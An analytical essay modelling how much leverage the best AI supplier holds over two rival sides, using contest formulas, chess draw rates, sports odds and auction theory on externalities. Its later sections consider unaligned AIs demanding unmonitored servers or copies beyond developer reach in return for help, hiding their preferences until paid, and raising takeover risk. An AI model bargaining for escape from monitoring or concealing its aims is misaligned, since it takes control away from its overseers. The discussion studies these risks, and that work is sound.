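The final that ended in October 2022 had an unusually low draw rate, 87.5 percent, mostly because one of the 17 players lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Among the other 16 players, 116 of 120 games were draws. Jon Edwards of the United States became champion on a tie-break, with 2 wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of everyone else.

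A player can usually win at chess only if the opponent makes a mistake. The Spectator notes that 75 percent of the games in the 20-game match of 1886 had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 percent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches, because modern players make far fewer mistakes. Engines make fewer still. The strongest engine may see further than the second strongest, but it cannot win if the weaker one already finds a move that holds the draw. Long thinking times give the weaker engine days to find that move. Edwards gave similar reasons in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023): almost all the finalists have powerful computers and know how to use them, no longer play weak openings, and know how to defend when they fall behind.

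The contest formulas can accommodate draws. In a version that Jia and colleagues describe, a side wins only if it outperforms the other by more than a certain margin, and otherwise neither side wins. The ratio form becomes

*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *c* · *B*ᵐ)

where *c* is larger than 1 and grows with the margin. If *c* = 99, two equal sides draw 98 percent of the time and each wins 1 percent of the time. Now make one side 5 percent stronger at *m* = 20, the contest in which it would win 72.6 percent of the time if draws were impossible. Its chance of winning rises from 1 to 2.6 percent, its chance of losing falls to 0.4 percent, and the remaining 97 percent are draws. If a draw leaves both sides with what they had, the stronger AI has gained its side very little, and turning it away would cost little.

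A large capability gap still matters. Edwards said that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from high-performance computing, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad. He partly attributed his own easy win over the reigning Russian champion to the same lack of computing power. A side whose AI is nearly as good as its opponent's can usually draw, because both AIs are good enough to avoid losing mistakes, but a side whose AI has fallen below that level can lose.

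The protection also depends on the starting position and the rules. The Top Chess Engine Championship makes engines begin from risky and unbalanced positions. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that only 47 percent of the games in the 2025 final between Stockfish and Leela were draws. Many of the wins are weak evidence of which engine is better, because the engines play each opening twice, switching colours, and an opening that is good enough for White may win for both of them. Correspondence players are trying a different remedy. Nickel organised a tournament, due to start in November 2025, to test a new scoring system for draws in which one player has more material. That player gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1, instead of 2 each, so a material lead too small to win the game would still earn extra points.

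## What is the second-best AI worth when the best one serves the opponent?

A side that loses the leading AI can still use the second-best one. How much that helps depends on the capability gap between the two AIs, the steepness of the contest and the balance between the sides. The logistic formula combines all three.

### What a side loses when the leader leaves

In its simplest form, the logistic function is

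*S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

where *x* is a side's advantage over its opponent multiplied by the steepness of the contest, and *S*(*x*) is its chance of winning. The chance is 50 percent at *x* = 0, 73 percent at 1, 88 percent at 2 and 99.3 percent at 5. A negative *x* is a disadvantage, so *S*(−2) is 12 percent.

Three quantities go into *x*, each already multiplied by the steepness:

- *s* is the balance between the sides apart from AI, and is positive for the stronger side.
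- *d* is the leader's edge over the runner-up.
- *D* is the leader's advantage over having no AI at all.

The balance *s* includes anything that favours one side. Hirshleifer cites T.N. Dupuy's study of the Second World War, in which equal forces did not have quite equal success, apparently because German units fought more effectively. Jia and colleagues point out that the party arguing for the truth may have a natural advantage in a lawsuit.

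The ratio form fits the same scheme because, as Jia and colleagues note, it becomes the logistic form when strengths are replaced by their logarithms. In that case, *x* is *m* times the logarithm of the ratio of strengths. A 5 percent advantage gives an *x* of about 1 at *m* = 20 and about 4.9 at *m* = 100.

At the start, the leader serves both sides. Its help cancels out, because adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the difference unchanged, and the side wins with probability *S*(*s*). Then the leader leaves this side and goes on serving the opponent. The side's chance falls to *S*(*s* − *d*) if it can use the runner-up, and to *S*(*s* − *D*) if it has no AI. Its loss, as a share of the prize, is

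*S*(*s*) − *S*(*s* − *d*) with a runner-up

*S*(*s*) − *S*(*s* − *D*) without one

These are the leader's leverage under competition and under monopoly, for a side that pays whether it wins or loses. (A leader that could threaten to serve the opponent exclusively might get more.)

If the sides are equal apart from AI, *s* = 0 and the loss with a runner-up is

1/2 − *S*(−*d*) = (e*ᵈ* − 1) / (2(e*ᵈ* + 1)) = ½ tanh(*d*/2)

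Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a curve that starts at 0, rises almost in a straight line and then levels off just below 1. The loss without a runner-up is the same expression with *D* in place of *d*. Dividing one by the other gives the share of monopoly leverage that survives competition:

tanh(*d*/2) / tanh(*D*/2)

The same result follows without the hyperbolic tangent. Let *w* be the chance that a side with the leader beats an equal side with the runner-up. If two equal sides both use the leader and one has to switch to the runner-up, its chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1 − *w*, a drop of *w* − 1/2. If the leader almost always beats a side with no AI, a monopolist's leverage is close to 1/2, so the share of that leverage that survives is about 2*w* − 1, the leader's win rate against the runner-up minus its loss rate. This holds for any contest that treats the two sides alike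 and has no draws, even if it isn't logistic. If the leader beats the runner-up three times out of four, about half of the monopoly leverage survives.

### How much of the monopoly leverage survives

All figures in the table are for *D* = 10 and two sides that are equal apart from AI. At this value AI is all but indispensable, since a side without it would beat an opponent that has the best AI about once in 22,000 contests.

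| Edge over the runner-up (*d*) | Chance of winning with the runner-up | Loss when the leader leaves (percent of the prize) | Share of monopoly leverage that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5 percent | 2.5 | 5 percent |
| 0.5 | 37.8 percent | 12.2 | 24 percent |
| 2 | 11.9 percent | 38.1 | 76 percent |
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 49.3 | 99 percent |
| No runner-up (*D* = 10) | 0.005 percent | 50.0 | 100 percent |

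An edge of 0.1 is about equal to a casino's advantage on one spin of American roulette. *The Gambler's Ruin* (Norton, 2022) explains that a bet on red wins in 18 of the wheel's 38 pockets, so the casino wins 52.6 percent of the time. With an edge this small, a side that has to use the second-best AI is barely worse off, and competition removes 95 percent of the leader's leverage.

The larger edges can be compared with those in professional sport. *How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) estimated the strength of every team in the four main North American leagues on the same scale as *s* and *d*. The estimates came from bookmakers' odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016, after a check that teams won about as often as the odds implied. The model explains each game's odds by the difference between the two teams' strengths, plus an advantage for the home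 team.

An edge of 0.5 is about what a basketball team gains by playing at home, where it beats an equal opponent 62 percent of the time. If one side loses the leading AI while its opponent keeps it, its chance of winning falls from 50 to 38 percent, as if it were playing away. The AI's provider can therefore demand up to 12 percent of the prize, about a quarter of what a monopolist could demand.

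An edge of 2 is slightly more than the 2007 New England Patriots, the strongest team in the data, had over an average American football team. The Patriots had an 87 percent chance of beating an average team on neutral ground, and they won all 16 of their regular-season games before losing the Super Bowl. A side with the second-best AI is in the average team's position. It still wins about one contest in eight, which is why a quarter of the monopoly leverage disappears.

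An edge of 5 is larger than any gap in the basketball data, where the strongest and weakest teams in 11 seasons were about 4 apart. With an edge this large, the runner-up hardly limits the leader. But the runner-up is still 5 points better than having no AI, so a side that used it against an equal opponent without AI would win 99.3 percent of the time. If the opponent had the leader, that side would win 0.7 percent of the time.

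These figures compare different runners-up in the same contest, varying *d* while holding *D* at 10. Now suppose the two AIs stay fixed and the contest changes. The runner-up always provides 95 percent of the leader's advantage over having no AI, so *d* is 5 percent of *D*. In a gentle contest with *D* = 1, 5.4 percent of the monopoly leverage survives, which is almost what ordinary price competition would leave. The share is 24 percent at *D* = 10, 76 percent at *D* = 40 and 99 percent at *D* = 100. The same runner-up is therefore a much poorer substitute for the leader in a steep contest.

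### When one side is already ahead

The second table repeats the calculation for unequal sides. Each row is one side, described by its chance of winning when both sides have the leader. The other columns give the percentage of the prize that side loses if only its opponent keeps the leader.

| Balance apart from AI (*s*) | Chance when both sides have the leader | Loss at *d* = 0.5 | Loss at *d* = 2 | Loss at *d* = 5 | Loss with no AI |
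|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3 percent | 0.4 | 4.1 | 49.3 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 88.1 percent | 6.3 | 38.1 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| 0 | 50.0 percent | 12.2 | 38.1 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| −2 | 11.9 percent | 4.3 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| −5 | 0.7 percent | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With an edge of 0.5, a side that is far ahead (*s* = 5) sees its chance of winning fall only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent when the leader leaves. That is a loss of 0.4 percent of the prize, compared with 12 percent for an evenly matched side. Without any AI this side would almost certainly lose, so a monopolist could demand nearly the whole prize, but it has almost no need for the best AI. Competition therefore protects it more than any other side in the table.

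In the same contest, losing access to the leader lowers the weaker side's (*s* = −5) chance of winning from 0.67 to 0.41 percent, so that side would give up only about 0.26 percent of the prize to keep the leader. That is still 39 percent of monopoly leverage, more than the 24 percent for an evenly matched side, because a monopolist could not get much from the weaker side either.

A side that pays only out of its winnings could promise the leader up to 39 percent of them if it is the weaker side, 24 percent if the sides are evenly matched, and 0.4 percent if it is the stronger side. The weaker side's offer looks the most generous, but that side would have to pay in fewer than one in a hundred contests, so an AI that judged offers by size alone would choose the wrong ally.

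A larger edge changes which side is most exposed. At *d* = 5, a side with *s* = 2 would lose 83 percent of the prize, while an evenly matched side can lose at most 50 percent because it had only an even chance to begin with. A side that is ahead has more to lose, and a large enough edge can take nearly all of it. The loss is greatest for a side whose lead is half the size of the edge, because the leader's departure then turns it from the favourite into an equally clear underdog. At *d* = 5, that is a side with *s* = 2.5, whose chance of winning drops from 92 to 8 percent.

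A side's own superiority protects it only if that superiority is larger than the AI edge. A small edge gives high leverage only when the sides are nearly equal, while a large edge also gives high leverage over a wide range of uneven contests, including some that looked safe for the stronger side.

### A close contest may not be a steep one

The provider of the best AI has strong leverage only if its edge is large compared with the contest's randomness. In a close contest with a lot of luck, either side may win whichever AI it uses, so the provider has little leverage. People call such a contest "tight", but they also use that word for a steep contest, where a small edge greatly changes the odds of winning.

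The scale of *d* already expresses the edge relative to luck. On this scale, the difference between the two sides' luck has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of about 1.8. An edge of 0.5 is a little more than a quarter of that, an edge of 2 is slightly larger, and an edge of 5 is almost three times as large. Half of the monopoly leverage survives at *d* = 1.1, an edge about 60 percent as large as the standard deviation.

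Baseball shows that a contest can be very close without being steep. Lopez and colleagues calculated how often the better of two randomly chosen teams would win on neutral ground. The median was 56 percent in baseball, 57 in ice hockey, 64 in American football and 67 in basketball. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, got the same figure for baseball without using betting odds. In about 163,000 games played over a century, the team lower in the standings won 44 percent. If the leading AI's edge over the runner-up were as decisive as the typical gap between two baseball teams, 12 percent of the monopoly leverage would survive. With the typical gap in basketball, 34 percent would.

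A small edge also counts for more when a contest has many rounds, as in a war of many battles. Lopez and colleagues simulated play-offs of different lengths and found that baseball would need series of about 75 games to be as predictable as basketball's best-of-seven play-offs. A team that wins 56 percent of its games wins a best-of-seven series 63 percent of the time and a best-of-75 series about 85 percent of the time. A basketball team that wins 67 percent of its games wins a best-of-seven series 83 percent of the time. The baseball-sized edge would preserve about 70 percent of the monopoly leverage in a best-of-75 contest, compared with 12 percent in a single game.

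Contests in which each side fights until its resources run out become steep in the same way. In the gambler's ruin, a problem that Abraham de Moivre solved in 1711, two players bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* gives the general solution. If both players start with *n* units and one wins each round with probability *p*, that player's chance of winning everything simplifies to

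*S*(*n* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)))

This is the logistic function again, with *n*, the number of losses in a row that either player can survive, as the steepness. Norton considers a roulette player who starts with 50 units and tries to double them. The casino wins 52.6 percent of the time if she stakes everything on one spin, and 99.5 percent if she bets one unit at a time. Its edge is about 0.1 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. In a contest of this kind, the same slight superiority would preserve 5 percent of a monopolist's leverage if one round decided everything, and 99 percent if each side could absorb 50 losses in a row.

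But the long game takes about 940 rounds on average, and the edge has to last throughout. At one round a day, that is more than two and a half years, long enough for another AI to easily overtake the leader. At one round a minute, as might happen if AI systems attacked and defended computer networks, it is less than 16 hours. In sports leagues, Lopez and colleagues estimated that teams lose between 31 and 46 percent of their advantage or disadvantage from one season to the next, depending on the league.

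Larger forces also make a contest steeper, as in Lanchester's battles with random hits. Ernst and Grigorescu (2016), in *Asymptotics for the time of ruin in the war of attrition*, studied a war in which one side loses a unit each round, and each side's chance of winning a round is proportional to its size. If both sides have about *N* units, a lead starts to matter at around the square root of *N*, and a lead of exactly that size wins about nine times in ten. That lead is 10 units, or 10 percent, for forces of 100, and 100 units, or 1 percent, for forces of 10,000. An AI worth 1 percent more troops would therefore make little difference in the smaller war but could decide the larger one.

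### Where the calculation could go wrong

In the long roulette game, a slightly worse AI is a large disadvantage only because there is a single prize, which goes to the player who ruins the other. If each of 100 rounds had its own prize, the side with the worse AI would win about 47 of them instead of 50, a loss of less than 3 percent of the total. With a single prize, its expected loss would be 49.5 percent of the total. A struggle for control of a government is closer to the single prize, while competition for customers or export markets is closer to the hundred small ones, even when the rivals and their AIs are the same.

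Neither side will know the edge *d* exactly, and uncertainty usually reduces what an evenly matched side should pay. If the edge is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the expected loss is 24 percent of the prize, compared with 38 percent for an edge that is certainly 2. The expected loss falls further if the supposed leader might be worse. With a 75 percent chance that it is better by 2 and a 25 percent chance that it is worse by 2, the expected loss is 19 percent.

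Uncertainty about the balance between the sides can matter more. A contest may look even only because nobody knows who is stronger. If *s* is equally likely to be 5 or −5, each side gives itself an even chance, but one of them is almost certain to win. At *d* = 0.5, the expected loss shrinks from 12 percent to about 0.3 percent, because the leader's small edge would probably not change the outcome. At *d* = 5, the loss is still 25 percent. Governments that cannot measure each other's strength may therefore wrongly think they are in a close contest where a small edge matters.

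The calculation assumes that AI strength adds to a side's other strength. It also works if AI multiplies an army's strength, because the logarithms in the ratio form turn multiplication into addition. The assumption does imply that odds multiply. If the leader's side beats the runner-up's side at odds of 3 to 1, and the runner-up's side beats a side without AI at 10 to 1, the leader's side should beat the side without AI at 30 to 1. Real systems may not follow this pattern. A runner-up that is weaker overall but good at defending against the leader would be a better fallback than its general capability suggests.

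A different failure would hurt the stronger side. In the second table, a large army makes up for a slightly worse AI, but it could not do so if the better AI disabled the army's communications, since troops who receive no orders add little. In the extreme case, the contest between the AIs decides everything and *s* has no effect. A side that had expected to lose 0.4 percent of the prize by using the runner-up would then lose 12 percent, the same as an evenly matched side.

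Jia and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to tell the logistic curve from one based on the normal distribution, and that one survey concluded this would take an unrealistic amount of data. The choice makes little difference here. With the same amount of luck, the stronger side's loss at *s* = 5 and *d* = 0.5 is about 0.36 percent of the prize with the normal curve and 0.43 percent with the logistic.

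Alternatively, the size of an advantage might not matter at all. Ben-Naim and colleagues reproduced a century of baseball standings with a model in which the team with the worse record wins 41 percent of its games, however much worse its record is. If AI worked like this, an evenly matched side would lose 9 percent of the prize by using the runner-up, and the same 9 percent by using no AI. All of the monopoly leverage would survive competition, but that leverage would be small. The share that survives therefore has to be considered together with the size of the loss.

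The calculation assumes that both sides fight to the end, but in one example in Hirshleifer's paper, one side gives up. The prize is worth 400 to the first side and 100 to the second, arms cost 1 a unit, and the steepness *k* is 0.04. The first side buys about 66 units of arms. The second buys none and still keeps 6.7 percent of the prize. Matching the first side would have cost it 66 for an even chance at the prize, worth 50 to it.

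If an evenly matched side could also keep 6.7 percent of the prize by submitting, losing the leading AI at *d* = 5 would reduce its share by about 43 percentage points instead of 49. Submitting would spare it the losses from fighting too, and a negotiated division might leave it with more if both sides kept to the terms.

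## What does the leading supplier gain by being able to help either side?

The withdrawal losses in the last section apply to a leader that serves both sides and then stops serving one. A leader that has not yet joined either side can ask for more, because it can offer each one exclusive help and tell it that the other is bidding. A side then pays partly to get the leader's help and partly to keep that help from its rival.

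### Ukraine's missiles

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) takes its title from a case in which the two biggest payers did not want the goods. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a nuclear arsenal that included 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for the old weapons, but they feared that another country, perhaps in the Middle East, would buy them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state and began dismantling the arsenal. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and $350 million towards dismantling, and President Clinton added another $200 million. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine wanted $3 billion in total to finish the dismantling.

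Ukraine's case illustrates the theory but does not test it, because Ukraine had a good reason to disarm even without aid. By one estimate, a working arsenal would have cost it more than $5 billion a year. Jehiel and colleagues say only that their theory "adds an economic element" to Ukraine's strategy.

In the paper's second example, the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China, rather than paying money, in return for China's agreement not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries. The paper also applies the idea to superstars, whom an employer will pay both for what they add to its profits and for what it would lose if a competitor hired them.

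### Why a buyer cannot simply stay away

In the model, a seller owns one object that buyers cannot share. Each buyer has a *valuation*, its gain from owning the object, and suffers an *externality*, a loss that depends on which other buyer gets it. If the seller keeps the object, nobody gains or loses. The seller announces the rules of the sale, and each buyer decides whether to take part. The seller cannot charge a buyer who declines or make it take the object.

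*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) gives an example with a patent. Two established firms have no use for the patent, but a newcomer would use it to take business from both. Suppose the newcomer would gain 6 and each established firm would lose 10. Selling to the newcomer brings in 6 at most. The seller can instead warn each established firm that the patent will go to the newcomer unless that firm pays. Each will pay up to 10, so the seller can collect up to 20 and keep the patent.

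Staying away does not protect an established firm, because it loses 10 if the newcomer gets the patent, whether or not it took part. As Jehiel and colleagues put it, buyers cannot "escape to the moon". The seller can therefore charge firms that receive nothing, and its best course may be to sell to nobody. That happens when every possible sale would do more harm to the other buyers than good to the one who gets the object. In general, the most the seller can collect is

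the sum of each buyer's worst loss + the largest net gain from a sale (or zero, if no sale has a net gain)

where the net gain is the new owner's valuation minus the losses of everyone else. With the patent, the worst losses are 10, 10 and 0, and the only useful sale has a net gain of 6 − 20, so the total is 20. If the newcomer's valuation were 25, the net gain would be 5 and the seller would do better to sell, for 25. In lecture slides on the paper, Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the seller as exploiting buyers' "worst fears". Every buyer ends up no better off than in the outcome it feared most.

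The seller does not need to know exactly how much each buyer stands to gain or lose. In another example from the 1996 paper, each of two buyers privately knows its own valuation of the object and the loss it would inflict on the other by owning it. Both figures could be anything from 0 to 1. The seller does best by keeping the object unless a buyer's valuation is above 3/4. A buyer below that level never gets the object but still pays 3/8. The seller expects to collect about 1.11 in total, compared with 0.42 in the best auction if neither buyer minded losing.

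Staying out of the bidding can help when there is a third buyer whom nobody fears much. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) discusses the fight for the mineral-water company Perrier between the French food group BSN and Italy's Agnelli family, the owners of Fiat. BSN proposed a deal that would give control to Nestlé, a powerful rival, apparently because it feared the Agnellis more. A contest between two sides has no such third buyer, so if one side drops out of the bidding, the leading supplier goes to its enemy.

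### One leader, two equal sides

Suppose that both sides already have the runner-up and are equal in every other way, so each has an even chance of winning. If the leader, with its edge *d*, joins only side A, A wins with probability *S*(*d*) and B with probability *S*(−*d*), on the same logistic curve as before. When a side is deciding how much to bid, it compares having the leader with facing it. The difference, as a share of the prize, is

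*S*(*d*) − *S*(−*d*) = tanh(*d*/2)

Exclusive help from the leader is worth twice what an equally matched side loses when the leader withdraws. It is worth 5 percent of the prize at *d* = 0.1, 24 percent at 0.5, 76 percent at 2 and 99 percent at 5. A monopolist offering exclusive help could also demand twice as much, so the leader keeps the same share of monopoly leverage as when it can only withdraw.

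The leading supplier earns no more by selling exclusive help to one side than by taking money from both sides to stay out of the contest. The table shows the most it can collect when the prize is worth 100 and *d* = 2.

| What the leader does | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only A | 88 percent | 12 percent | 76 | 0 | 76 |
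| Helps neither side | 50 percent | 50 percent | 38 | 38 | 76 |
| Helps both sides | 50 percent | 50 percent | 38 | 38 | 76 |

The totals match because whatever one side gains, the other loses. A sale to A produces no net gain, so the leader collects only the sum of the two worst losses, 38 + 38. After paying, each side expects to keep 12 in every row, the same as if the leader had joined its rival. In the second row, the sides pay the leader three-quarters of the prize even though it does nothing.

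The leader can collect this money through a simple auction. Jehiel and Moldovanu's work on nonparticipation shows that when two buyers submit sealed bids, the winner pays at least the loser's valuation plus the loss the loser fears if its rival wins. Here, that is again 38 + 38.

The sides don't have to be equal for this to hold. At *d* = 2, a side with an 88 percent chance of winning would lose 38 percent of the prize if it alone lost the leader's help, and its opponent would lose 10 percent if it alone did. Exclusive help is worth the sum, 48 percent of the prize, to each side. The leader can again collect that amount by selling to one side or by charging both to stay out.

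But if the sides value the prize differently, the leader earns more from one course than from the others. If winning is worth 120 to A and 100 to B, the leader can collect up to 91 for helping only A and up to 84 for staying out. If exclusive help would make the war more destructive, however, B's losses would exceed A's gain, and the leader, like Ukraine, would earn more by staying out.

The last row of the table goes beyond the 1996 model, in which only one buyer can have the object, such as a missile, but both sides can run the same AI system at once. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) studies a seller of information, which is also easy to copy. In its main example, two merchants must guess which of two products a customer wants, and an online platform knows the answer. A merchant gains 1 by guessing right and loses an amount α if its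 competitor guesses right. The platform's revenue rises with α, because a larger α strengthens its threat to inform only the competitor.

The merchants' own knowledge limits what the platform can charge, much as the runner-up limits the leader. Suppose α = 1, so that one merchant's gain is the other's loss. If both merchants buy, both guess right and each scores 0. A merchant that refuses while its competitor buys scores −1/2 on average if it guesses at random, but −1/4 if it guesses right three times out of four, so better private information halves the penalty for refusing. It also limits how bad the platform's advice can be, since a merchant will ignore advice that is worse than its own guess. Similarly, a leader could not sell good help to one side and deliberately poor help to the other for long if the poorly served side could tell that the runner-up's help was better.

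### Which promises the leader has to keep

Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to its rules, including threats it would later prefer not to carry out. In the patent example, suppose one established firm refuses to pay. The seller is supposed to punish it by selling to the newcomer for 6, but the other established firm would still pay up to 10 to prevent the sale. If the seller takes the 10, the firm that refused is protected without paying. Each established firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other to pay, and a seller that can charge only the firm that gets the patent collects 10 instead of 20.

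Being able to help either side makes the leader's threat against A easier to believe. If A refuses, no third party will pay to protect it, and the leader can earn up to 38 by helping B, so carrying out the threat is profitable.

The leader's promise of exclusive help is harder to believe than its threats. If A pays 76 for exclusivity, B will then offer up to 38 to catch up, and the leader will be tempted to accept. Economists who study supply contracts know this problem well, and Jehiel and colleagues quote Preston McAfee and Marius Schwartz's remark that committing to customers about "one's dealing with third parties can be especially difficult". A side that expects to be cheated will pay only 38, the value of not falling behind. The other side will pay 38 for the same reason, so the leader still collects 76. When the sides are equal, the leader loses nothing by being unable to promise exclusivity.

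A promise to help neither side is the hardest one to sell, because an AI cannot easily show that none of its copies is helping either side. Ukraine could show that it was destroying its missiles, and its supporters could pay as the work went on. The LessWrong post *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a similar problem with an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover, which people can probably check only long afterwards unless they also take away its means of attempting one. An AI that nobody trusts to stay neutral can still be paid the same total for helping both sides.

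Selling to a harmless third party may not reassure the two sides either, because the buyer could resell. In a model described in Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey, owners can resell the object until a deadline and cannot promise not to. The object always ends up with the same firm, whoever owned it first. In the survey's example with four firms, the group would be better off if a different firm owned the object, but the firms that would lose by a sale cannot block it.

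### Could the two sides agree to pay nothing?

If both sides refuse to deal with the leader, each keeps its even chance and expects 50 instead of 12. Jehiel and colleagues show that buyers who cannot pay one another cannot sustain such a pact. Once B has refused, the leader can offer A exclusive help for slightly less than the 38 it is worth, and A does better by accepting. The result depends on this limit on payments, which they think is realistic where antitrust law punishes collusion. They thought some collusion between the United States and Russia was likely, but found it harder to imagine Washington paying Middle Eastern countries not to buy.

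If the buyers can pay each other, they can usually find a pact that beats whatever the seller offers, but the seller can usually find an offer that tempts a buyer to break it. In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that no arrangement is stable unless one buyer's valuation is at least twice the total loss that its purchase would cause the others. In a two-sided contest, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so this condition is never met.

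Suppose the two sides have agreed to refuse the leader's help, and the leader then offers it exclusively to A for 20. A would expect 88 − 20 = 68 and B only 12. B could pay A 30 to turn the offer down, which would leave A with 80 and B with 20. But B would do better to buy the leader's help itself for 20 instead, which would leave B with 68. A would then expect only 12, and the bargaining could start again.

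The result suggests that a shared interest is not enough to make the sides cooperate. They might still cooperate if inspections and penalties discouraged betrayal, which the result leaves out. Jehiel and Moldovanu give the example of South Korea's high-speed rail contract in the early 1990s, for which Siemens, the Anglo-French company GEC-Alsthom and a Japanese consortium were competing. The German and French governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to bid together, which would have reduced competition and let them share the profit. Both companies refused and kept bidding separately.

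### If the supplier wants freedom instead of money

A company that supplies AI can take payment in money, but an AI with its own aims may want something else. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, another LessWrong post, suggests that some AIs may want things soon, such as computing power or a guarantee that nobody will run copies of them on certain inputs. Others may want resources in the distant future or control over all future copies of themselves. The taxonomy of barriers sorts payments by how freely the AI could spend them and how much long-term influence they would give it. Payments that offer both seem the most likely to help an AI seize power later.

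There is little evidence about what present systems want, or whether they want anything. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked, instead of misleading the experimenters. When they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected, Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money had no more effect than a promise to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models.

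An AI's aims determine the least it will accept, which could be far less than the most a side would give. According to the notes on cooperation, a millionth of the universe's resources might satisfy some AIs almost completely. Others could demand too much for a deal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that has an even chance of taking over and values twice the resources twice as much. It would turn down any offer of less than half of everything. At *d* = 0.5, the two sides together would give the leader at most 24 percent of the prize, so such an AI would refuse their offers even if the prize were everything. Forethought recommends training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which would make them willing to accept less.

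Distrust pushes the AI towards payments that people cannot take back. In an example in the notes on cooperation, people offer an AI half of all future resources, but there is only an even chance that they will pay. The AI halves the offer's value again because it cannot trust the evidence it sees, which leaves the offer worth 12.5 percent of those resources to it. The taxonomy points out that even money already in an AI's account is insecure while the law does not let the AI own property, and it favours payments that are quick, irreversible and easy for the AI to verify. Small payments of this kind would do little damage, but in a contest for a large prize, the AI could reasonably demand servers under its own control or copies of itself outside its developer's reach. A side that regretted the bargain could not undo it, and the AI has less reason to keep its part of the deal once it has been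 paid.

Removing an AI's restrictions in return for its help also harms the other side, because the AI may later take power from both. In the 1996 model, by contrast, a buyer pays the seller in money, which affects nobody else. The seller collects everything that the outcome is worth to the buyers, so it chooses the outcome with the greatest total value, at least when it knows their gains and losses.

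Suppose the leading AI will help any side that stops monitoring it, and each side that agrees adds an independent 40 percent chance that the AI eventually takes everything. The prize is again 100 and *d* = 2. If both sides refuse, each expects 50. If only A agrees, it has an 88 percent chance of winning but only a 60 percent chance of keeping the prize, so it expects 53. If B agrees, A expects 7 by refusing and 18 by agreeing. Each side does better by agreeing whatever the other does, so both agree and expect 18 instead of 50. The AI then has a 64 percent chance of taking everything.

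With an edge of 0.5, neither side would accept a 40 percent risk, but both would accept 19 percent. These figures assume that losing to the AI is no worse for a side than losing to its rival. A government that thinks losing to the AI is worse will accept less risk, like the fictional President who shut down Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

The AI may also care which side wins. Jehiel and colleagues note that their model can easily include a seller that suffers when a particular buyer gets the object. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side, and the AI values a win by A 20 more than a win by B. At *d* = 2, B would bid up to 76 for exclusive help, but A could get it for about 61. If the difference were worth more than 100 to the AI, even B's highest bid would be too low to persuade it. Its threat to join B would then be empty, and A could get its help for nothing. An AI that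 prefers one side therefore has a reason to hide its preference until it has been paid.

The bargaining also assumes that one party decides which side gets help. Transformer notes that nobody knows whether an agreement with one running copy of a model would bind the others. If A negotiates with the copies on its own servers while B holds the model's weights, A's copies can't withhold the AI from B or promise that B's copies will stay out of the contest.

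## What did small edges do in Olympic swimming and high-speed trading?

In most conflicts, nobody can measure one supplier's edge over another. Olympic swimming and share trading are easier to study because clocks record who won and by how much. In both, a supplier offered contestants something slightly faster than they could get elsewhere, and many decided they had to have it.

### A swimsuit worth 2 percent

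In February 2008, Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a $550 full-body swimsuit that NASA had helped design. The suit squeezed swimmers into a smoother shape, and its polyurethane panels repelled water and probably helped them float. Mark Schubert, the US team's head coach and a paid Speedo spokesman, said it gave a 2 percent advantage. Michael Phelps's coach, Bob Bowman, said swimmers were taking 2 percent off their best times, according to Iowa State University's *ISU professor, co-designer of Speedo's LZR Racer*.

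In a 50-second race, 2 percent is a full second. Phelps won the 100-metre butterfly at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, a race of about that length, by 0.01 seconds. Suppose luck typically changes a top swimmer's time by 0.8 percent from one race to the next. A swimmer with a 2 percent advantage would then beat an otherwise equal opponent about 96 times in 100, and one with a 0.5 percent advantage would win about 67 times.

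The 2 percent was mainly a gain over older suits. Speedo claimed 5 percent less drag and 4 percent faster starts, sprints and turns than with its previous model, according to the Los Angeles Times article *As swim records fall, high-tech suit faces scrutiny*. The studies reviewed in *High-Speed Swimsuits and Their Historical Development in Competitive Swimming* (Trinidad Morales, Tamayo Fajardo and González-García, 2019) put the gain from the 2008 suits at 1.5 to 3.5 percent, also compared with earlier performances.

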